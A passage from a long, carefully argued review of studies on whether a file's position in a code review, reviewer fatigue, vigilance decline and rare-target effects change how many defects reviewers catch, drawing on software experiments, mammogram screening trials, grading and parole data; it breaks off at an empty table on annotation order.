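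They had no direct record of which bugs reviewers had missed, so they used a proxy. For each file in a pull request, they looked at the next pull request that changed the same file. If it included a change to that file with a message containing a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they labelled the file as having had a latent bug, meaning one the earlier review had let through. This gave them 756,814 cases, about 57% of them labelled as having a latent bug.

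The share rose from 56.7% for files in position 1 to 61.5% for files in position 30. Labelled files were on average in position 8.95 and the others in position 8.58. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data, was 0.044. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The difference is still statistically significant because there were so many files.

The base rate of 57% is a reason to doubt the proxy, because reviewers are very unlikely to have missed bugs in more than half of all the files they approved. The figure is high partly because it covers only files that someone changed again. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that a later fix may repair a bug older than the review, or may be routine maintenance. Many of the labels probably have nothing to do with what the reviewer missed.

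This noise could hide a large effect as well as produce a false one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 51 of every 100 files get the label for unrelated reasons and another 6 get it because a reviewer missed something. If reviewers missed 50% more in late files, the 6 would become 9, but the overall share would rise only from 57% to 60%. A rise of a few points is therefore compatible with either a serious position effect or none.

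Comparing positions also means comparing pull requests of different sizes, because only those with at least 30 files have a position 30. The share of labelled files varies much more with the size of the pull request than with position. It was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than twenty. Files in large pull requests therefore had a rate above 59% wherever they were in the list, so being thirtieth could account for at most about two and a half percentage points. A fairer test would compare early and late files in pull requests of the same size.

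A file's position in these projects also depends on where its name falls in the alphabet. Rahman and colleagues point out that files early in the alphabet may more often be core code that many other files rely on, and such code tends to have more faults whatever the order of review. That would raise the rate for early files and hide some of a position effect, though other naming habits could do the opposite. The researchers repeated the analysis on program code alone and found much the same pattern, but did not control for how complex each file was or how often it changed.

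Rahman and colleagues also found that the odds of any given file receiving a comment fell by 8.7% for each extra file in the pull request. This result concerns the length of the list, not a file's place in it, since their model has no term for position. It needn't involve tiredness either. If a reviewer always commented on exactly two files, the chance for each file would fall from 40% in a pull request of five files to 20% in one of ten. That drop is steeper than the one they observed, so reviewers apparently comment on more files in larger pull requests, but not proportionally more.

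The study therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiments. Its main result is in the same direction as theirs, but the difference is small and has too many other possible explanations.

### Do reviewers follow the list?

All of these studies define position by where a file appears on the screen, which may differ from the order in which a developer reads the files. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) examined the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. They used only the first round of review and one reviewer per pull request, so that other people's earlier comments would not influence the order. The comments were out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of the reviews.

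A review counted as out of order if the reviewer went back to an earlier file even once. The 44.6% would therefore include someone who read every file from top to bottom and then returned to the second one to add a remark, so it doesn't show that nearly half of reviewers ignore the list. We also can't learn anything from the comments about files that a reviewer read without commenting.

Reviewers who departed from the list order stayed closer to it in larger reviews. Among the out-of-order reviews with comments on three files, 77% began with a file other than the first of the three, close to the roughly 80% expected if reviewers had commented in a random order. With comments on ten files, only 49% did, compared with about 90% expected from a random order. Files can also be much further down the list in large reviews.

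Some of the departures from the displayed order had an obvious logic. About a fifth of the out-of-order reviews went strictly from the largest change to the smallest. Of the reviews that covered both tests and production code, 29% dealt with all the tests first. Neither pattern accounts for most of the departures, and both became less common as the number of files grew.

Bouraffa and colleagues also found that reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the files, 42.1% against 39.0%. They suggest that review tools should encourage people to depart from that order. But the difference may arise because a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to go out of order at least once.

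Other sources also indicate that reviewers partly follow the order in which files are shown. Bacchelli reports that at one company more than half of reviews started with the first file shown, and almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one down. In Olewicki and colleagues' experiment, reviewers also tended to open the files in the order shown, although some started from the bottom.

The 25-point gap for the corner-case bug is therefore the effect of listing a file last, averaged over all developers, including any who read the files in a different order. The effect on those who actually read it last may well be larger, but the effect of listing is more useful for deciding how a review tool should order files.

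### What developers believe

After the review, Fregnan and colleagues showed the developers both bugs and asked whether position had influenced their ability to find them. Most said it had not (72.6% for the corner case and 76.4% for the missing break). The researchers see a mismatch between what developers think affects a review and what actually does.

Developers' reports that position made no difference to them conflict less with the difference in detection rates than they seem to. If 61% of developers find a bug in the first file and 36% find it in the last, moving the file changes the outcome for about 25 in every 100, assuming that nobody does better when it comes last. The other 75 would have found the bug in both positions or missed it in both. So if 73% of developers say that position made no difference to them, they could nearly all be right. But none of them can know which group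 they are in, because they reviewed the file in only one position.

In a later survey, *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked 1,355 developers from 67 countries whether the order of files had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. About 8% answered "yes" and about 56% answered "maybe". The paper combines these answers when it reports that 63.9% expressed concern or uncertainty, so that figure does not show that most developers believed file order had affected them.

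The two questions also differed, since a developer can think that position didn't matter for the bug they were just shown but may have mattered at some point in their career. Survey respondents may also have cared more than most developers about file order. More than half of those asked thought alphabetical order was a poor choice, and only 10.2% thought it was the best one. Several wrote that they pay less attention to files near the end of the list.

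In the same survey, 42.4% of developers said they normally review files in alphabetical order. Based on the paper's counts, 71% of this group answered "yes" or "maybe" to the question about missed bugs, compared with 59% of those who choose their own order. If position does affect reviews, developers who follow the alphabetical order would have more reason to worry about it, but the difference between the groups comes almost entirely from "maybe" answers.

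## Does the type of defect change the effect?

Listing a file last instead of first made a clear difference to how many developers found the corner-case bug, but no clear difference to how many found the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this is because the corner-case bug takes more thought to find. A developer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that a developer can spot without following the rest of the function. If attention falls towards the end of a review, developers should miss more corner cases but still catch missing `break` statements.

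Some of the developers' explanations fit this idea. One who missed the corner case admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. Another, who found the missing break, had made the same mistake before and now routinely looks for it.

But developers found the two bugs about equally often overall (52 and 50 of 106), which is surprising if the missing break takes much less thought to find. The explanation could still hold if finding the missing break depends mainly on habit. Developers who habitually check for it would find it, and others would miss it, wherever the file appeared, so position would matter little. However, Fregnan and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

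### Is there a difference to explain?

Position had a statistically significant effect only for the corner case. The confidence interval for the missing break was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the corner case, so we would have to test the difference between the two effects to find out whether the bugs differ. The paper's abstract states that position matters for one bug and not for the other, but its results section draws no conclusion about the missing break.

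The test uses the logarithms of the odds ratios. The standard error of each logarithm, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a to d are the numbers of developers who found or missed the bug in each position.

| | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Missing break | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The standard error of the difference is √(0.40² + 0.39²), or 0.56, so the difference is about 1.15 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.25). If position affected both bugs equally, about one experiment in four would still show a gap at least this large. A single odds ratio of about 2 would fit both results well.

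This calculation treats the two bugs as independent, although the same developers looked for both. That seems reasonable because Fregnan and colleagues found that developers who caught one bug were hardly more likely to catch the other (p = 0.888).

The experiment also can't distinguish a difference between the bugs from a difference between the groups, because the developers who saw the corner case first also saw the missing break last. If this group happened to contain slightly better reviewers, they would find more of both bugs, which would make the position effect look larger for the corner case and smaller for the missing break. This group did find more, with 58 finds out of a possible 112, against 44 out of 100 in the other group.

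If the true difference were as large as the estimate, an experiment would need about 630 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, it would show only that these two bugs differ. With one bug of each type, the cause could be any other difference between the two files. Rahman and colleagues' much larger data set doesn't help, because they did not separate bugs by type.

### Defects that need two pieces of code

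There is better evidence that some defects demand more of a reviewer's memory than others. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers reviewed one small change and two large ones from an open-source text editor, taking a median of 84 minutes in total. The changes contained 22 bugs, most of them planted and six of them delocalised.

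One delocalised bug involved two pieces of code, neither of which looks wrong by itself. A function took a column's old position followed by its new position, but the code that called it passed them in reverse order.

Forty-five of the developers also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Baum and colleagues compared the scores with the number of bugs each developer found, using Kendall's τ, which, like Spearman's ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalised bugs (p = 0.019) and −0.01 for other bugs.

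Here too, one significant correlation and one near zero do not prove that the two differ. With 45 people, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, and Baum and colleagues did not test the difference. But they predicted the correlation with delocalised bugs in advance, which makes it more credible than an explanation devised afterwards.

Fregnan and colleagues cite this result to support their suggestion that reviewers may use up their working memory on the first few files. But their corner-case bug was not delocalised. It was a boundary check that left out one value, and the documentation was directly above the faulty line. Baum and colleagues counted very similar boundary errors among the bugs that a reviewer can find in one place, and working memory made no apparent difference to finding those bugs. The Baum study therefore gives no particular reason to expect file position to affect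 the corner-case bug more than the missing break.

Time is a more promising explanation. Developers who spent longer reviewing found more delocalised bugs (τ = 0.44) and more bugs overall (τ = 0.35), and both correlations were stronger than the one with working memory. In the file-position experiment, the last file was on screen for less time than the first. If developers rush the last file, they may skip the documentation and still notice a missing break. But people who take longer may be more motivated or careful, so these correlations don't show how much extra time would help.

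### The same type of bug in small and large changes

Baum and colleagues also compared how often developers found swapped arguments, like those in the example above, in small and large changes. In the small change, 38 of 50 developers (76%) found the bug. One of the large changes contained two such bugs. Of the 25 developers who reviewed it as their first large change, 9 (36%) found one and 8 (32%) found the other.

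This large drop for a single type of bug is due more to the size of the change than to position. Going by the average review times, developers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, which had 31 lines, and about 3 seconds per line on the large one, which had 490. They may have been unable to keep so much code in mind, or unwilling to read it as closely. If memory were the limit, the drop should have been larger for developers with lower memory scores, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of that.

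The small change always came first, so some of the drop could be due to the order of review. The large changes came in random order, which allows a fairer test. The 25 developers who reviewed the same large change second found the swapped arguments about as often as those who reviewed it first (10 and 8 times for the two bugs, compared with 9 and 8). Yet across all bug types, developers found an average of 3.68 bugs in the first large review and 2.98 in the second.

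Developers were no less likely to find swapped arguments when these came late in the review. If a late position reduces detection most for demanding bugs, detection of swapped arguments should have fallen by more than the average. But with only 25 developers in each group, the study could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points.

### Does a better order help?

A delocalised bug has at least two positions, one for each piece of code involved. The distance between them may matter more than how late either one appears. A reviewer who reads a function's definition immediately before the code that calls it has little to remember, even at the end of a long review.

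Baum and colleagues proposed a theory that a good order keeps related parts of a change close together and presents information before the reviewer needs it. To test the theory, they gave each developer two large changes to review, one in a better order and one in a worse order, and measured bugs found per hour.

| | Developers | Median bugs per hour, better order | Median bugs per hour, worse order | p-value |
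|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst orders that keep each file together | 18 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Best and worst orders that may split files up | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Two poor orders, with files kept together or split up | 14 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 0.67 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The top row is the closest to an ordinary pull request, and its result is encouraging but uncertain. In the second row, the worse order had a slightly higher average but a lower median. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 developers, and many who started the experiment dropped out.

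Developers did notice the order, and 26 of the 50 thought the change in the worse order was the more complicated of the two, while 13 thought the opposite. One described a badly ordered change as "pure code chaos". But a developer who finds a change confusing doesn't necessarily miss more bugs in it. The comparison also combined bugs of all types, so it doesn't show whether a good order helps most with delocalised bugs, as we would expect from the theory.

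### Bugs, naming and tests

The test-first experiment by Spadini and colleagues compared two broader types of defect: bugs, such as faulty boundary checks and a copy-and-paste error, and maintainability issues, such as functions that did more than they should.

Reviewers found fewer defects in whichever code came second, but the drop was mainly in maintainability issues for production code and in bugs for test code, so neither type was consistently more sensitive to order. The two changes contained only nine bugs and five maintainability issues between them, so one unusually easy or hard defect could have skewed the result for its category.

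A third set of reviewers saw only the production code. They found 28% of its bugs, the same share as the reviewers who had read the tests first. Many developers in the accompanying survey and interviews said that tests help them understand what a change is for, but reading the tests first did not help reviewers find more bugs in the production code. Any understanding they gained may have offset some loss of attention, since they reached the production code later.

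The interviews and survey suggest another reason why the effect might differ by defect type. Several developers said that they give tests a lower priority when time is short. One wrote that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get", and preferred to be careless with the tests rather than with the production code. If reviewers choose where to save effort, late losses should fall on the defects they consider least important, which need not be the hardest to find. That would fit the small loss of bugs in production code. It would not explain the corner case, because charging customers the wrong price is a serious defect.

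### When someone has already left a comment

Reviewers often see other people's comments as they read. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether a comment about one bug makes reviewers more likely to find similar bugs and less likely to find different ones. This would be a carryover effect that depends on the type of defect.

Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the matching pair. In one change, the comment was about a null-pointer bug, which makes a program crash when it receives an empty value. In the other, it was about a corner case.

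| | Found after seeing the comment | Found without the comment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second null-pointer bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.2 (2.2 to 67.9) |
| Corner case in the same change | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.0) |
| Second corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.8 (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Null-pointer bug in the same change | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.6) |

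The comment about the null-pointer bug had a large effect. Developers do not usually check a function's inputs for this kind of bug, because they expect whoever calls the function to have done so. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook. On this view, a comment about a corner case adds little because reviewers already look for corner cases.

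The evidence that the two comments had different effects is suggestive but not conclusive. Applying the same test as before to the top and third rows gives a p-value of about 0.07. The null-pointer comment may also have made developers less likely to find the other type of bug. The share who found it was 15 points lower after that comment, but a group of about 40 is too small to tell whether that was chance.

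Reminding reviewers of a particular mistake could counter the usual position effect. If a comment on the first file mentions an unchecked empty value, a reviewer may be more likely to catch the same mistake in the fifth file than at the start of the review. This could only help with mistakes that recur. The two bugs in the file-position experiment were unrelated, so finding one gave no clue to the other.

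A long list of comments may have a different effect from a single one. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developers started with a review written by ChatGPT, which listed nearly nine issues on average. These developers mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT's review had mentioned. They found a median of 50% of the planted defects, the same as developers who started from nothing, even though the ChatGPT reviews had identified 42% on average. If the developers had searched as well as usual and independently of the AI, the two together would have found around 70%.

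Tufano and colleagues found that developers who began with the AI's review reported more issues overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and the number of serious defects found did not increase. A single comment may remind reviewers of something to look for, while a full review may make them think the code has already been checked. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

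### Predictions by type of defect

The predictions in this table come from the explanations above, and the last column gives the strength of the evidence for each.

| Type of defect | Predicted effect of coming late | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case that contradicts the documentation | Reviewers miss it more often | Moderate: a 25-point drop in one experiment, with a single bug |
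| Familiar pattern, such as a missing break | Little or no effect | Weak: a nine-point drop that may be chance, and no reliable difference from the corner case |
| Delocalised defect | Reviewers miss it more often, especially if the pieces are far apart | Weak: a link with working memory, but no drop between the first and second large reviews, and no separate test of distance |
| Bug in test code | Reviewers miss it more often if they give tests a low priority | Moderate: a drop from 40% to 17%, but with the tests hidden behind a button |
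| Maintainability issue in production code | Reviewers miss it more often if they give bugs priority | Moderate: a drop from 21% to 8%, with the production code hidden behind a button |
| Bug that reviewers rarely check for, such as an unexpected empty value | Reviewers miss it anywhere, unless an earlier comment reminds them | Moderate for the reminder, none for position |

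## Is reviewer fatigue the cause?

A developer who misses a bug in the last file may be tired, but a rested developer might also miss it for other reasons. Attention decrement, as Fregnan and colleagues use the idea, depends on a file's position. The fifth file gets less attention because it is fifth, whether the reviewer reaches it after ten minutes or an hour. Fatigue depends on how long someone has been working, including before the review began, so a developer who opens a pull request at the end of a long day should do worse on every file in it. Reviewers may also raise their decision threshold as they go, or deliberately save effort on whatever seems least important. Learning has the opposite effect, since practice on the early items should make people better at the later ones.

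| | Depends on | Faults found late | False alarms late | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decrement | Place in the list | Fewer | No clear prediction | No recovery until a new list starts |
| Fatigue | Time worked | Fewer | As many or more | Recovery |
| Higher threshold | What the reviewer has come to expect | Fewer | Fewer | Possible return to the old threshold |
| Saving effort | Importance of the item and time available | Fewer, mainly in low-priority items | Probably fewer | Little change |
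| Learning | Number of items seen | More | Fewer | Little change |

These explanations can overlap. A tired reviewer may decide to save effort, for example, and less effort may mean less attention.

### The vigilance decrement

The usual argument for fatigue comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies book *Workload Transition*, traces this research to British airborne radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more German submarines the longer they watched.

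In a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised for the Royal Air Force, people watched a clock hand move in steps for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

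Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by giving people a half-hour break, as you would expect if they were tired. But *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call or feedback on their performance also worked, though neither gives much rest. Urging people to pay attention made no difference.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. According to the review, many early studies found that people raised their threshold but kept the same sensitivity. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in these experiments make very few false alarms. If someone makes one false alarm in the first half hour, a higher threshold can remove only that one but may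 remove many hits. The standard calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity even if there was none.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they included the names of some creatures without four legs as lures, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with these lures, the threshold rose but sensitivity did not fall. According to the 2025 review, it would go too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls. The review also describes a third possibility, supported by more recent analyses, that people have lapses in which they stop paying attention altogether.

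People's threshold for reporting a signal can rise even when they aren't tired. Craig argued in 1978, based on the results of 30 studies, that people at first expect too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

A more basic reason to be careful about applying this research to code is that a bug stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, and can still be found if the reviewer goes back. In the clock test, anyone who looked away for a second could miss the jump. Donald Broadbent, a leading vigilance researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signals last.

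### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target present in either 50% or 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

The effect also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of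 illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect with two thresholds. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they also give up searching sooner, but neither change requires fatigue.

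Rarity is a property of the whole batch, so it does not by itself make the last file worse than the first. It could do so if reviewers learn as they go. A developer who expects bugs at the start may expect fewer after each clean file, and so read the next one less carefully. (The gambler's fallacy predicts the opposite, that a run of clean files makes people readier to flag the next.)

The file-position experiment offers little support for the idea that reviewers miss later bugs because they have come to think the code is clean. Developers who missed the bug in the first file found the one in the last file only slightly less often than those who had found the first bug (35% against 43%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

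The size of the rare-target effect in ordinary code review is hard to guess. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which it appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Developers may not learn about a missed bug for weeks, if ever. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, and that people missed far fewer targets when they could correct themselves. Developers can usually correct themselves too, at least until they approve the change.

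Boredom may matter more than either threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. If that is right, long runs of clean items could cause late misses in people who are bored but not tired, though a change with five files leaves little time for boredom to build up.

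### A trial with 1.2 million women

The best evidence on position in long batches comes from breast cancer screening in England. Two specialist readers separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers usually work through a batch in the same order, so if they become less alert towards the end, they will be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader would make their least alert periods fall on different women.

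Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in a randomised trial at 46 screening centres. The trial covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch and 360 readers. For each batch, software randomly chose whether the two readers worked in the same order or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
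|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancer detection rate | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recall rate | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Disagreement between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned the trial to detect one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which is just outside the interval, so the result rules out a benefit that large. It is also indirect evidence against a large drop in detection towards the end of a batch, because reading in opposite orders should then have helped. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but there was no benefit in the other 16 either.

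Position may still have affected individual readers in the trial. In an unplanned analysis of the first reader's decisions alone, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the reader recalled 6.4% of the women in first position and 4.6% of those in fortieth. Yet the odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at both positions (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.93 to 1.05), and most of the missing recalls would have been false alarms. A manager who counted only recalls would have seen a fall of more than a quarter and might have concluded that the readers were getting tired.

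Readers often went through several batches without stopping. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 women's cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

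The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a batch to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly, so overall accuracy improved. Differences between the women can't explain the pattern, because it held whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards.

Rest seems to have lowered the readers' threshold for recalling women, with no clear gain in sensitivity. Readers recalled more women again after a break of 20 minutes or more, and more still after a night's rest. This looks like recovery from fatigue, but the extra recalls were largely false alarms.

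The finding on cancers is imprecise, and the data are consistent with either no loss of detection or a moderate one. For every five more women since the last break, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find a small fall in detection. Over the first 100 women after a break, detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000 (about 5%) and false alarms by 10 per 1,000 (about 19%). The English estimate implies a fall in detection of about 4% over the same number of women, so the two studies may not disagree. Both are consistent with readers requiring stronger signs before they recall a woman. Because screening readers recall many women on slight signs,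 becoming stricter mostly prevents false alarms and misses few additional cancers.

Cancer screening is closer to code review than the clock test is, because the readers set their own pace and the image stays on the screen. If attention always declined with position in the batch, readers should have missed many more cancers at the end, and they did not. But they had to record a decision for every woman. Code review leaves much more room for saving effort, because a developer can approve a whole pull request without having looked properly at the last file.

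### Marks and parole

Most studies of real decisions have no independent record of which decisions were right, so it is harder to tell whether fatigue was involved. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Wang, Pei and Li, 2024) analysed marks from a large American university. Its grading software, Canvas, listed students alphabetically by surname unless the grader changed the setting. Students whose work was graded later received lower marks and ruder, more negative comments, and they complained more.

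Scores for students at the two ends of the alphabet differed by about 0.6 points out of 100. The gap reversed for the few graders who worked from Z to A, which is good evidence that grading order caused it rather than some difference between the students. A gap of this size would seldom change anyone's grade, but it always affects the same students.

The researchers suspected fatigue, and the complaints do suggest that the quality of grading fell. But a grader who has seen the same mistake thirty times may have become less patient with it. A general theory of reviewer fatigue would also have to explain why the graders took off more marks as they went on, and so apparently flagged more faults, while the mammogram readers flagged less.

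The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour began each session at about 65% and fell to nearly zero by the end. The paper suggests that making one decision after another wears judges down, so they fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

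This interpretation assumes that the cases before and after a break were alike. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported that they were not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Favourable rulings would therefore become rarer towards the end of a session even if the judges never got tired.

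Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for lawyers. By the critics' figures, if every case at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall by only 20 percentage points, much less than the drop in the original data. But early and late cases may also have differed in other ways.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, identified another way that favourable rulings could drop before a break without tiredness. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones. If judges avoid starting a case that looks likely to run into their break, the last cases before it will tend to be quick ones, which are mostly refusals. His simulations showed that this could account for part of the drop. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, but he did not conclude that there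 was none.

The parole data are poor evidence for fatigue because the order of the cases was not random. A code reviewer who saves the files that look easy for last would create the same problem, since they would write fewer comments towards the end even if they stayed alert.

### How long should a code review last?

Guides to code review often advise stopping after 60 or 90 minutes. A common source is Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), published by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. The book includes a study of about 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco.

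The study was large, but it can't show when reviewers get tired, because it counted only the defects that developers recorded, not the ones they missed, and didn't assign developers to longer or shorter sessions. Its clearest findings were that developers recorded fewer defects per line when changes were large and when they read quickly. In its published advice, SmartBear justifies the time limit mainly by the general idea that performance drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work.

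Michael Fagan proposed an older limit of two hours in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), which described formal inspection meetings at IBM. He wrote that teams seemed to find errors less efficiently after about two hours and to improve again after doing something else. We would expect this recovery if fatigue were the cause, but Fagan was reporting what he had observed in practice, not the result of an experiment.

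Even a careful measurement of bugs found per minute could be misleading, because reviewers tend to find the easy bugs first. Suppose a change contains eight bugs and a reviewer finds half of the remaining bugs every half hour, so four in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The rate falls by three quarters even though the reviewer is just as capable.

Other professions limit continuous work more strictly, on similarly doubtful grounds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention rules that require a break every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. They argue that these rules rest on laboratory research that may not apply to people who set their own pace. In one airport study, screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

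The evidence doesn't support treating an hour as the point at which reviews stop being effective. A 60-minute limit can still be reasonable because it has little downside, and a developer who feels tired has a good reason to stop.

### Fatigue in a short review

Reviews in the file-position experiment lasted a little over half an hour on average, judging by how long the first and last files were on screen. Reviews in Olewicki and colleagues' experiment were typically much shorter. These reviews ended well before any limit that guides recommend.

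A vigilance decrement is unlikely because code does not disappear, developers set their own pace, and mammogram readers in similar conditions kept finding cancers at about the same rate for an hour or more. The timing alone does not exclude it, since half of the loss in laboratory tasks comes in the first 15 minutes. Developers could also have arrived tired from other work, but that should have affected the first file as well as the last.

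Longer sessions give a better chance of seeing fatigue. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, which typically lasted well over an hour, the first large review took 30.0 minutes on average and the second 20.7. Developers found 19% fewer bugs in the second, but spent 31% less time on it. Dividing the averages gives about 7.4 bugs an hour in the first review and 8.6 in the second. (Detection of swapped arguments hardly changed.)

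If the developers had been too tired to concentrate, they should have found fewer bugs per hour, but they found more. This fits people who had got used to the task and wanted to finish it. However, the higher hourly rate is only weak evidence of learning, because reviewers tend to find the easy bugs first, so a shorter review would have a higher rate even without learning.

Two other details point towards effort rather than fatigue. Before the experiment, the developers reported how tired they felt and how many hours they had already worked that day. Baum and colleagues dropped both measures from their statistical model because neither was strongly enough related to the number of bugs the developers found. Reviewing time also fell less among developers who took part one at a time in a quiet room at their company than among those who took part online, even though both groups had the same amount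 of code to review. The company group may have felt more obliged to do the job properly, although it was small and may have differed in other ways.

Saving effort is therefore more likely than fatigue to cause late misses in short code reviews. It explains why developers spend less time on the last file, and it is consistent with what developers told Spadini and colleagues, that they give low-priority code less care when time is short. It need not be deliberate. A developer who understands the purpose of a change after three files may feel that the review is nearly done and read the rest to confirm that impression. In practice, saving effort is hard to distinguish from attention decrement, which is a description of the same decline that doesn't include a cause.

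Reviewers could also be applying a higher threshold for commenting on later files. A developer who has already left several comments may notice something odd in the last file and let it pass. None of the code-review experiments reported false alarms by position, so their results can't rule this out.

Fatigue is a more plausible cause when people work for hours on hundreds of similar items, as many labellers do. Even then, a labeller who flags fewer posts as the day goes on may mostly be raising fewer false alarms, as the mammogram readers did.

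## Do labels change as a batch goes on?

People labelling tweets became slightly less likely to call them hateful or offensive as they worked through a batch of fifty. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 US-based members of Prolific, an online panel. The researchers had randomly grouped the tweets into 60 batches and randomly ordered each batch. Fifteen people labelled each batch, marking whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

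Beck and colleagues counted each label as 1 if the person flagged the tweet and 0 if not, then fitted a straight line to these values against the tweet's place in the batch. The slope is the change in the probability of a flag from one place to the next, so the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth is 49 times the slope.

| | Slope per place | Change over 49 steps |
|---|---|---|
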